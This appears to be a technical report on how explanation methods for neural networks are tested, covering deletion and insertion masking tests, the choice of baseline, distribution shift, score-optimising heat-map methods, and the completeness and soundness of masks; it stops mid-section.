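# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of explanation methods

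## Explanation methods and the resources a test of them may use

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained neural network and returns an account of why the network gave a particular output. Such methods are needed because the network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why one photograph was labelled "desk" and another "chair". The methods themselves need testing because there are many of them and they can conflict about the same network and input. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note this conflict in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers that propose ways of evaluating explanation methods.

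An intrinsic evaluation needs only the trained network, its data and the explanation. An extrinsic evaluation also needs an outside resource, such as a newly trained network or a panel of human judges. Outside resources usually make a test slower and more expensive, so it matters how much a tester can learn without them.

### What goes in and what comes out

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, or heat map, which gives a score to each feature of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attribution method as an algorithm *M* that takes the network *f*, an input *x* and a label *a*, and returns *m* = *M*(*f*, *x*, *a*), a list of numbers with one entry per coordinate of *x*. *M* may use any part of *f*, including its intermediate layers and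 its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes).

One of their examples is a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network assigns it the label "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. A user can request a heat map for either label. Each map holds 50,176 scores, one for each pixel in a 224 by 224 grid. The two maps should differ because different pixels should support each label.

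Gradient ⊙ Input, a simple way to compute the scores, multiplies each input value by its gradient. On a linear model, the scores are the exact contributions of the inputs to the output. If the model computes 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and the input is (4, 1), the scores are 8 and 3, which add up to the output, 11. A deep network is not linear, and its gradient describes its behaviour only very close to the given image. Other methods therefore cover up parts of the image and record how the output changes, or search for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. Instead of a heat map, some methods return a few influential training examples, a simpler model that imitates the network, or a sentence in English.

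### Why nobody has the answer key

A researcher can test an image classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones, but explanations have no such list of correct answers. Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can supply something like it. The correct explanation would describe the network's internal reasoning, and anyone who already had that description would not need the explanation method.

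An odd heat map is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map marks the branch behind the bird. The network may really rely on branches, or the network may be fine and the explanation method wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot tell which by looking at the picture, and that a wrong guess leads them to lose trust in a sound network or keep trusting a flawed one.

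Even when the network is completely known, explanation methods can give different scores because "importance" has several reasonable meanings. For example, if a function returns the larger of two input values and both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. A method that scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature is removed therefore gives both features 0. A method that scores each feature by the output it produces alone gives both 1, and one that shares the credit equally gives each a half. Anyone testing an explanation method has to choose one of these meanings, explicitly or implicitly.

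### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two of the things people want from an explanation and often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on reasons that people wrote will produce human-sounding reasons for a network's decisions, but nothing ties those reasons to the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes the explanation for the network's actual reasoning.

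Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps mark random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind more convincing, so they rely on the network at the right moments and do better at their task, even though every heat map is unfaithful. The case is deliberately extreme, but a weaker link between convincing explanations and correct outputs would produce a smaller gain of the same kind.

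From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement of explanations or human-provided "gold" labels. A person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the network, and labels that record what people consider relevant reward explanations for matching human expectations. The argument is strong against such labels but weaker against labels that come from knowledge of the network. Someone who built a network by hand, or controlled what it could learn, knows something about the right explanation that doesn't depend on what people consider relevant.

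Since nobody can observe faithfulness directly, testers look for its expected consequences, and each choice of consequence brings an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use at the time:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
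- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

None of these assumptions is reliable. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the idea that different models must share their reasoning, and cite work in which two models behaved alike but had radically different inner workings. The function that returns the larger of two values breaks the independence assumption, because the effect of removing one value depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg report that others use this assumption, mainly to justify erasing the top-ranked words and checking whether the decision changes, but they do not endorse it themselves.

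They also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is useful. An explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the network. They would rather testers measured how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Where the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from

This report uses Gupta and colleagues' definition of intrinsic evaluation, under which a test may use the dataset and the network, but no separately trained networks and no human evaluation. Deletion and insertion tests, which hide or reveal pixels in heat-map order and track the network's output, fit this definition. Human evaluation is excluded because a speckled mask may look like an artefact to a person and still matter to the network's decision, so how a mask looks to people is a poor guide to what drives the output.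 Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not show whether anyone can understand the explanation.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are older than their use for explanation methods and used to mean something else. In language processing, an intrinsic evaluation judges a component on its own, and an extrinsic evaluation judges it by its effect on a larger task. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, traces the distinction to a 1996 textbook by Sparck Jones and Galliers, who contrasted a system's own objectives with its function in its setting. For a parser, which works out the grammar of a sentence, an intrinsic evaluation counts correct parses, and an extrinsic one measures the parser's effect on the answers of a question-answering program. For a summariser, an intrinsic evaluation might assess fluency and an extrinsic one whether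 the summaries help in a search engine.

Under the older distinction, an evaluation that uses human judgments can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. Researchers commonly check word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) against human ratings of how similar two words are. Poliak counts this as intrinsic, but the human ratings would make it extrinsic under the definition by Gupta and colleagues. The two uses agree on benchmarks that train a new classifier on top of a network's sentence representations, which Poliak classes as extrinsic because the classifier serves an external task.

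In the older field, academic laboratories often could not run proper extrinsic evaluations, so researchers used intrinsic ones as substitutes. The distinction matters because intrinsic results might not correlate with extrinsic ones, and Poliak lists several areas where this is a concern, including text generation and text mining. Some later work on word vectors did find a correlation, but he still treats the general problem as open.

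Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, applied the older sense of the terms to explanations. They count their own experiment, in which people played a trivia game with a computer teammate, as extrinsic because it measured whether explanations helped real players at a real task. They define an intrinsic evaluation as one that relies on the explanation alone. Their example is a test that compares heat maps with the weights of a simpler model, such as a linear one, which are taken as the correct answer.

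That example shows that papers use different terms for the same test. Feng and Boyd-Graber call the comparison with a linear model intrinsic, but it is extrinsic under the definition by Gupta and colleagues because somebody has to train the linear model. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists the same comparison, with logistic regression as the simpler model, as "functionally-grounded".

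Two other uses of these words can mislead a reader. "Intrinsically interpretable" often describes a model that people can read directly, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree. The phrase claims a property of the model and doesn't refer to a kind of test. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim needs checking, because researchers once treated attention weights, which control how much a language network draws on each word, as inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, apply the two words to explanation methods, calling Grad-CAM intrinsic because it works from the network's internals and SHAP extrinsic because it changes the input and records the output. They also surveyed 54 medical professionals, of whom 30 chose the Grad-CAM heat maps alone as useful in practice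 and 3 chose SHAP alone. In the terms used here, that survey is an extrinsic evaluation of both methods.

### Three levels that cut differently

The best-known way to classify these tests is by who takes part in them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. An important comparison is with how much explanations written by other people would help those users. Human-grounded evaluation also uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and computes a formal proxy for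 explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation, which uses a proxy in place of human experiments, most appropriate once such experiments have validated the class of model the proxy belongs to. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Later authors use the term somewhat differently. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, functionally-grounded evaluation checks how well the explanation reflects the model, which is closer to faithfulness than to readability.

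Every intrinsic test is functionally-grounded, and every test with human participants is extrinsic. The two schemes differ on tests that have no participants but need outside resources. One such test removes the top-ranked pixels from a whole dataset and trains a new network on what is left. Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme classes this as functionally-grounded, like a deletion test that takes minutes, but in the terms used here it is extrinsic because it needs extra training. Comparing heat maps with boxes that annotators drew around objects is also functionally-grounded but extrinsic, since it has no participants but depends on human work that the network did not need.

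### What each family of tests consumes

| Test | Trained network | Data | Altered weights | New training | People | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or reveal features in heat-map order | yes | yes | no | no | no | intrinsic |
| Completeness and soundness of masks | yes | yes | no | no | no | intrinsic |
| Additivity and stability checks | yes | yes | no | no | no | intrinsic |
| Randomise the weights, compare explanations | yes | yes | yes | no | no | intrinsic |
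| Switch off internal parts the explanation names | yes | yes | weights or activity | no | no | intrinsic |
| Train on shuffled labels, compare explanations | yes | yes | no | yes | no | extrinsic |
| Remove features or training examples, retrain | yes | yes | no | yes | no | extrinsic |
| Compare with a simpler model's weights | yes | yes | no | yes, but cheap | no | extrinsic |
| Planted ground truth | made for the test | often made for the test | sometimes set by hand | usually | no | extrinsic |
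| Overlap with human-drawn boxes | yes | yes | no | no | annotators | extrinsic |
| Human judgement or task performance | yes | yes | no | no | participants | extrinsic |

The last column shows how much computation a test takes and what it depends on, not how good the test is. Retraining and deletion tests are both meant to measure faithfulness, while overlap with human-drawn boxes mostly measures plausibility. An intrinsic test can also take a lot of computation. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so a test that needs a heat map for every label needs 1,000 heat maps per image.

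Dembinsky and colleagues draw up a similar scale with five steps, according to whether a test examines only the explanation, observes the model, alters the input, alters the model or requires a special set-up from the start. They sort the tests in the literature into 41 groups. The largest group, which compares explanations with a known or annotated answer, has 119 references. The group that perturbs inputs in the order of the explanation has 75, and the group that retrains has 10. These figures count papers that proposed a test or a variant of one, so they do not measure how often researchers use it. The scale puts weight randomisation and retraining on the same step, since both change the model. The table, however, counts weight randomisation as intrinsic, because overwriting a layer with random numbers takes moments, whereas retraining repeats the work of making the network.

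### A rule for the boundary cases

Some explanation methods involve a good deal of training, so a rule for classifying tests has to say whether that training counts as part of the test. Training done for the test makes it extrinsic, but training that produces the explanation does not.

Masking networks show why the rule is needed. Some methods train a second network to output a mask, a choice of which pixels to keep and which to hide. Gupta and colleagues scored two such methods on intrinsic measures alongside their own, which trains no second network but runs 2,000 optimisation steps to find each mask. They scored all three the same way, by using the mask to alter the image and then running the original network on the result, so the test uses the same resources however the mask was made. Training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites another network's internal activity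 as a few active components at a time, is likewise part of making the explanation.

Whether using a tool makes a test extrinsic can depend on who uses it, the explanation method or the tester. Some methods fill the hidden part of an image with pixels from a generative model, which is a separately trained network. If the explanation method uses the generative model to find its mask, the test can still be intrinsic. If the tester uses it to fill in the pixels during scoring, the test is extrinsic. Filling them with grey, blur or a patch of another image from the dataset would keep the test intrinsic. Using a language model in place of human judges also makes a test extrinsic, even though no person takes part.

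People supplied the class labels in most datasets, so in a loose sense nearly every test depends on human judgement. Class labels still count as data, because they were already there for training the network and identify what is in the picture. A box around the object counts as human input, because it is an extra annotation that the test uses as a claim about where the explanation should point.

Gupta and colleagues applied the rule inconsistently. In their appendix, they note that retraining makes a test non-intrinsic, and they class the best-known retraining test as extrinsic. Yet their list of "more intrinsic" methods includes BAM, a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim. They describe only its images, which are objects pasted into unrelated scenes, but BAM also relies on networks trained specially on those images. In the same passage, they discuss a check that trains a network on shuffled labels,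 without noting that it also needs a new network. Under the rule, both BAM and this check are extrinsic.

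## Masking tests on the trained network

A masking test hides the pixels that a heat map ranks as most important first. If the heat map has found the pixels that matter, the network's output should fall quickly. An image network needs a full grid of pixels every time it runs, so the tester has to replace each hidden pixel with another value, called the baseline value. Most problems with masking tests come from this replacement.

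### Deletion and insertion

The two most popular masking tests are deletion and insertion, which date from 2018. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, set them out in a form that translates into these steps:

1. Pick a label, usually the one to which the network gives the highest probability.
2. Sort the features by their heat-map scores, highest first.
3. For deletion, replace the top feature with its baseline value, run the network and record the label's probability. Then do the same with the top two features, the top three, and so on until no original feature remains.
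4. For insertion, start from an input made entirely of baseline values and restore the original features in the same order, recording the probability each time.
5. Average the recorded probabilities. The average is the area under the curve that plots probability against the share of features hidden or restored.

Let *d*(*k*) be the label's probability with the top *k* of *N* features hidden, and *r*(*k*) its probability with only the top *k* features visible. Then:

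Deletion = [*d*(1) + *d*(2) + … + *d*(*N*)] / *N*

Insertion = [*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*N*)] / *N*

A good heat map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives it the label "dog" with probability 0.9. Masking the patches in one heat map's order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.2. Masking them in another's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, for a deletion score of 0.475, so the first heat map is better by this test. The test uses only the order of a heat map's patch scores, not their size.

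Deletion tests whether the top-ranked features are necessary for the network's prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If a photograph shows two dogs and a heat map marks only one, the map scores well on insertion because one dog is enough for the label, but badly on deletion because the other dog stays in view. Many researchers therefore report insertion minus deletion as a single score.

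Definitions vary between papers. Some record the network's raw score for the label instead of the label's probability. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that hides features from the bottom of the ranking upwards. With the same baseline, this curve uses the same masked images as insertion, in reverse order, so the areas under the two curves add up to 1 and the second area adds no information. The usual deletion test, which starts from the top of the ranking, does add information.

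Both tests also assume that one ranking can serve for every number of visible features. Møller and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity, meaning that the best set of each size must contain the best set of the size below it. They concede that it is unrealistic for many models. For example, a model might use three features, where A alone gives a probability of 0.5 and B or C alone gives 0.2. A with either of the others gives 0.6, B with C gives 0.95, and all three give 1. The best pair therefore leaves out A, the best single feature. An order that starts with A has an insertion score of 0.70, while the order B, C, A scores 0.72, so the ranking that puts the most useful single feature last scores higher. Møller and colleagues reply that anyone who draws a single heat map has already accepted the assumption. That is fair, but it means the limitation applies to heat maps as well as to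 the test.

### The same tests for text

Researchers who work on text often use a shorter version of the two tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER. The tester takes a set *R* of top-ranked words, such as the top tenth, and computes two differences:

Comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without *R*)

Sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness corresponds to deletion and should be high. Sufficiency corresponds to insertion and should be low, because a good set of words on its own keeps the probability close to its original value. Suppose a network labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.95. The probability falls to 0.60 without the word "engrossing" and to 0.90 with that word alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency 0.05. Averaging each score over several sizes of *R* gives something close to an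 area under a curve.

### The choice of baseline value

The baseline value can determine which explanation scores best, even for a simple model that is fully understood. Consider a linear model that computes 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, with an input of (1, 1) and an output of 5. Across the dataset, the first feature averages 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the tester hides a feature by setting it to zero, hiding the first lowers the output by 3 and hiding the second lowers it by 2. If the tester uses the feature's average instead, the output falls by 0.3 and 1.8 respectively, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

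The order of the deletion scores also reverses when the baseline changes. With zero as the baseline, hiding the first feature first gives outputs of 2 and then 0, which average 1, and the opposite order averages 1.5. With the averages as the baseline, hiding the first feature first gives 4.7 and then 2.9, which average 3.8, and the opposite order averages 3.05. A tester will therefore prefer the heat map that puts the first feature on top if the baseline is zero, and the other heat map if it is the average.

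Neither tester has made a mistake. Replacing a feature with zero measures how much it contributes to the output in total, while replacing it with its average measures how much it makes this input differ from a typical one. The first feature is nearly always close to 1, so it makes little difference on the second measure. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list zeros, the average, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input as common replacement values. They argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they used. Masking tests also depend on these assumptions, so researchers should report them for the tests too.

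In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the linear result. With zero as the baseline, hiding feature *i* lowers a linear model's output by its weight times its value, *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Any method that ranks features by that product gets the best possible deletion score. These methods include Gradient ⊙ Input, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input), occlusion and RISE (which averages over many random masks). When the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by *w*ᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank features by weight alone, then score best.

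That last step is wrong. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest deletion score, and this is the reverse of Saliency's order. In the model above, adding noise to the first feature first gives an average output of 7, compared with 6.75 for the opposite order. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ under one baseline and on *w*ᵢ under the other.

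The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Picard and colleagues used over 15 attribution methods to generate more than 20,000 explanations for two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They scored the explanations with 11 baselines of four kinds: added noise, a single value such as zero or the average, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and baselines that keep part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of methods by deletion varied greatly between baselines, so a researcher could choose a baseline that makes a preferred method rank higher.

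Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a measure that depends less on the baseline. Picard and colleagues tested this on 14,000 ResNet50 explanations, with 12 methods and 10 baselines, and found the combined score as unstable as either score alone. They suspect that the earlier experiments had left out the baselines that remove the most information.

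Møller and colleagues found a stable ranking when they switched the baseline between noise, zero and blur, but they compared only three methods on one network. With the zero baseline, their own method scored 0.47, RISE 0.27 and Integrated Gradients 0.19. When gaps are that wide, the ranking can stay the same under a change of baseline that would reorder methods with closer scores.

### Lost evidence or a strange input

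The output may fall because the masked image is unlike the training images, and not only because the network has lost evidence. A network trained on ordinary photographs may respond badly to an image with thousands of scattered black pixels, whichever pixels are black. This difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the tester cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the missing dog and how much to the unfamiliar kind of image.

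Hiding an equal number of random pixels is a partial control. If that lowers the probability to 0.4, the heat map's ranking accounts for only 0.1 of the fall. The control is partial because random pixels are scattered and top-ranked pixels often form clumps, so the two masked images are not equally unusual.

To measure how unusual the masked images were, Picard and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on the masked image at each step of a test with its activity on the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images they classed as out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. The exact shares depend on the cut-off chosen, since distance has no natural one. The contrast still makes sense, because insertion starts from an image with no original content and deletion starts from a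 real photograph.

One apparent strength of insertion is that it ranked the methods on the ResNet50 in much the same order whichever baseline the testers used. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange starting image, because insertion favours whichever method brings the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps. The stable ranking therefore reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar images as much as how faithful the heat maps are.

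The obvious response is to find a baseline that removes information without making the image strange. Picard and colleagues found that the more an existing baseline lowered the network's scores, the further it pushed the image from the training data. Many baselines are also not neutral, because the network treats even a grey area that looks empty to a person as a pattern like any other. In most cases, the network confidently predicted particular classes even when the image contained nothing but the baseline.

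Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can restore the very feature the tester removed. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known case in which a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heat map marks the snow and the tester removes it, but the generative model fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, which puts snow back in. The network's probability for "husky" stays high, so the heat map gets a bad score even though it is correct.

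They propose their own baseline, found by searching for an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero while keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. It gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, but the search has to be repeated for every network and may not find the best image. Defining "no information" by the activity in one layer is also an assumption. Another remedy is to retrain the network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but this makes the test extrinsic.

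### How much of the text each method keeps

Some testers of language models try to reduce the shift by hiding words at random, with probabilities set by the explanation's scores. If a word has a score of 0.8, the tester keeps the list of numbers representing that word 80% of the time and otherwise sets the list to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this "soft" test has its own bias.

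The soft test measures the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-word predictions before and after masking. Let *D*₀ be the distance when every word is zeroed, *D*ₖ the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and *D*ᵣ the distance when high-scoring words tend to go. Then:

Soft sufficiency = max(0, *D*₀ − *D*ₖ) / *D*₀

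Soft comprehensiveness = *D*ᵣ / *D*₀

Higher values are better on both measures, unlike on the original sufficiency score. The bias arises because the share of words the test keeps equals, on average, the explanation's mean score. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps most of the text, so the model's predictions stay close to the original ones.

Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had 0.089, and a method called Value Zeroing kept 8 and had 0.032. The test isn't measuring faithfulness, because random scores beat every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and had 0.138.

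Their correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, π, by raising every score to a power α chosen so that the scores average π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Taking their square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. The tester repeats this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

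After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models Huang and Chan tested, as they should. The comprehensiveness results were still odd. On one dataset of short film reviews, random scores reached 0.466 with one of the models, higher than all eight real methods. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't say whether the top-ranked words are wrong or the model needs more context.

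Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but for one model this lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. On the other four datasets it averages 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of both plain attention weights and Value Zeroing. A score above 1 means that a partly blank text changed the model's predictions more than a completely blank one did. The partly blank text holds more information, so lost information cannot be the whole cause. Controlling how much text remains does not remove the distribution shift, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their masked inputs may still differ from natural text.

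### Methods that optimise the test score

A masking score depends only on the network, the input and the heat map, so a method can search for the heat map that scores best. This search is difficult because the test sorts pixels by their heat-map values. A tiny change in one pixel's value usually leaves the order, and therefore the masking score, unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so the usual training methods can't use it to improve the heat map. In 2026, two groups avoided this problem by replacing the sort with a smooth approximation during training.

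Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce heat maps. For each training image, they pick a random number *k*, add random noise to the heat map's scores, and keep the *k* highest-scoring pixels. They fill the rest with zero, blur or noise, and adjust the second network to raise the original label's probability. Because *k* varies, the second network learns a pixel ranking that works for any number of pixels kept. Their method uses six values of *k* per image instead of the whole curve, which gives only a rough estimate for any one image. By a bound they prove, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 sampled points in the worst case. Training can tolerate rough estimates because the errors average out over many images.

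Ra-NEM was compared with eight other methods on four image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images. Its insertion minus deletion score averaged 0.494, ahead of 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other, VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE.

Møller and colleagues know of no earlier method that optimised the curves directly, but Schinagl and colleagues discuss one, Metric-Driven Attributions. It searches for the best order separately for each image, which takes 13.6 seconds per heat map on a vision transformer. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score, and it produces a heat map in 0.016 seconds. On 50,000 images, their method had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. Training for a few more steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649.

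Optimising an explanation for a score does not guarantee the best score. Metric-Driven Attributions, which does this, had an insertion score of 0.611 in the same comparison, while TIS had 0.638 and also a better deletion score. TIS removes groups of image patches and measures the effect on the output, without optimising either curve.

### High scores through a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined the explanations produced by optimising only the insertion score. Their optimiser searches for five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image, and averages them into a heat map. On a ResNet50 it reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of 11 established methods. Its deletion score, 0.207, was the worst of all the methods, so the pixels that were sufficient for the label were not necessary for it. The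 heat maps looked like scattered fragments.

They then checked whether the network was still reaching its answer in the same way. A late layer of the ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, each responding to some pattern in the image. On the original image, they switched off channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the label's probability most, until that probability had halved. Then they ran the insertion test again with those channels off. The ratio ρ is the new insertion score divided by the old one. A low ρ means the score depended on the channels behind the original prediction.

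The share of the score that remained without the channels that had supported the original prediction, ρ, was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the established methods reported and 0.82 for the optimiser. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the number of channels removed does not explain the difference. The optimised masks were recovering the label through other parts of the network.

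An even simpler check used an all-black picture. The optimiser still found masks that made the network predict a requested class for at least 92.8% of the classes tried on each network. The picture contained no evidence for any class, so the network must have responded to a pattern created by the masking itself, such as the mask's shape.

Zhang and McMillan also propose a fix, a filter that blocks any adjustment during the search that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the original image. The strict version of the filter lowered ρ to 0.42 and the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%. It also lowered the insertion score to 0.590, which cut the optimiser's lead over the best established method from 0.283 to 0.024. Most of that lead had therefore come from adjustments that the filter blocks.

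The ρ check has limits. Switching channels off puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and replacing them with their average activity sometimes gave ratios above 1. On a vision transformer, where the researchers hid image patches instead of switching off channels, the optimiser's ratio of 0.453 was no worse than the 0.467 and 0.462 of two ordinary methods. The black-picture check did separate them there, with a success rate of 99.5% for the unfiltered optimiser and 0.1% for the filtered one.

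### Whether optimising the score is legitimate

The argument for optimising a heat map directly is that, if testers take a high insertion score and a low deletion score to mean that a heat map is faithful, searching for that map is more honest than using a rule of thumb and hoping it scores well. Møller and colleagues add that respectable methods already search for a small region that preserves the label, and that optimising the whole curve does this for every size of region at once.

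Schinagl and colleagues also have evidence that Ra-NEM's gains extend beyond the curves they trained it on. On the ResNet50, hiding the top 16.8% of Ra-NEM's ranking was enough to change the predicted label, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Ra-NEM's heat maps changed less than those of other methods when a little noise was added to the image. They changed almost completely when the network's weights were randomised, which suggests that they depend on the network. Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on two further masking tests and on overlap with the outlines of objects.

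The argument against optimising a method for a score is that the score is then no longer good evidence that the method works. If an ordinary method does well on insertion without being designed to, that gives some reason to think it found the right pixels. An optimised method would do well whether it found the right pixels or a weakness in the test, and Zhang and McMillan showed that large weaknesses exist. The additional masking tests are only partly independent, since they also hide pixels and run the network on the result.

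The heat map is meant to explain the original prediction, so it should be compared with the parts of the network that produced that prediction. This holds even if the detour counts as real behaviour on the grounds that the network does give the label to those masked images.

It isn't known how far this problem affects the two trained methods. Both include precautions. Ra-NEM trains with three kinds of baseline, and Schinagl and colleagues rank whole regions of the image because they expected that ranking single pixels would let the method exploit quirks of the network. A method that learns one rule for thousands of images can probably also exploit such quirks less than one that searches on each image separately. Neither group checked whether the masked images used the same internal channels as the originals. Optimising the score is a reasonable way to make heat maps, but the score is then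 weak evidence that they are faithful, so their faithfulness needs a different kind of test.

### What a masking test costs

Each masked input takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, so the amount of computation depends on how many points the tester measures along the curve.

| Test of one explanation | Forward passes on masked inputs |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, one set of words | 2 |
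| Deletion and insertion, 16 steps each | 32 |
| Deletion and insertion, 224 pixels at a time | 448 |
| Huang and Chan's two corrected scores, 19 levels with 15 random samples each | 570 |
| Deletion and insertion, one pixel at a time on a 224 by 224 image | 100,352 |

Few people need the setting in the last row, because when Schinagl and colleagues varied the number of steps used in training from 4 to 32, the results barely improved beyond 16. Longer texts also require more computation in Huang and Chan's test, which they repeat at every fifth generated word.

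Comparing ten methods on 1,000 images, at 448 passes per image for each method, takes about 4.5 million passes. Repeating the comparison with each of 11 baselines brings the total to about 49 million. The ρ check also requires a search through the channels for every image. Choosing the first channel of a ResNet50 takes up to 2,048 trials, though each trial reruns only the few layers after the channels.

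## Completeness and soundness of masks

A high insertion score shows that the pixels a mask keeps are enough to produce a label, but not that they caused the label on the full image, because another mask may produce a different label from the same image.

Suppose a linear classifier has four features that contribute +3, −2, +1 and −1, and it outputs "yes" when the total is positive. The full input totals +1, so the output is "yes". A mask that keeps only the positive contributions gives +4, which seems to prove "yes", but a mask that keeps only the negative ones gives −3, which seems to prove "no" just as well.

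Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave one photograph a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A search for a mask supporting "frog" still found one with an insertion score of about 0.71, compared with about 0.90 for the "bird" mask. As with the all-black pictures in the previous section, the network may respond to the mask's shape as well as to the pixels it keeps. This weakens the evidence for the "bird" mask too, because the same search produced both.

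### The two scores

Gupta and colleagues borrow their remedy from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove any false statement. The statement here is "the network gives image *x* the label *a*", and the network's probability *f*(*x*, *a*) measures how true it is. The heat map *m* is the proof, and its insertion score *g*(*x*, *a*, *m*) measures how convincing the proof is.

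A method is α-complete for an image and a label if *g* ≥ α*f*, and β-sound if *g* ≤ *f*/β. Completeness therefore requires a convincing mask for a probable label, and soundness rules one out for an improbable label. The scores for one image and one label are:

Completeness: α(*x*, *a*) = min{ max(*g*, ε₁) / *f*, 1 }

Soundness: β(*x*, *a*) = min{ max(*f*, ε₂) / *g*, 1 }

Both scores are at most 1, and higher is better. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ stop negligible probabilities from dominating the result. A label with a probability below ε₁ has a completeness of 1, and an insertion score below ε₂ always counts as sound. With ε₂ = 0.001, the "frog" mask has a soundness of 0.001/0.71, or about 0.0014.

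The worst-case versions take the lowest score over all labels for each image and then average over images:

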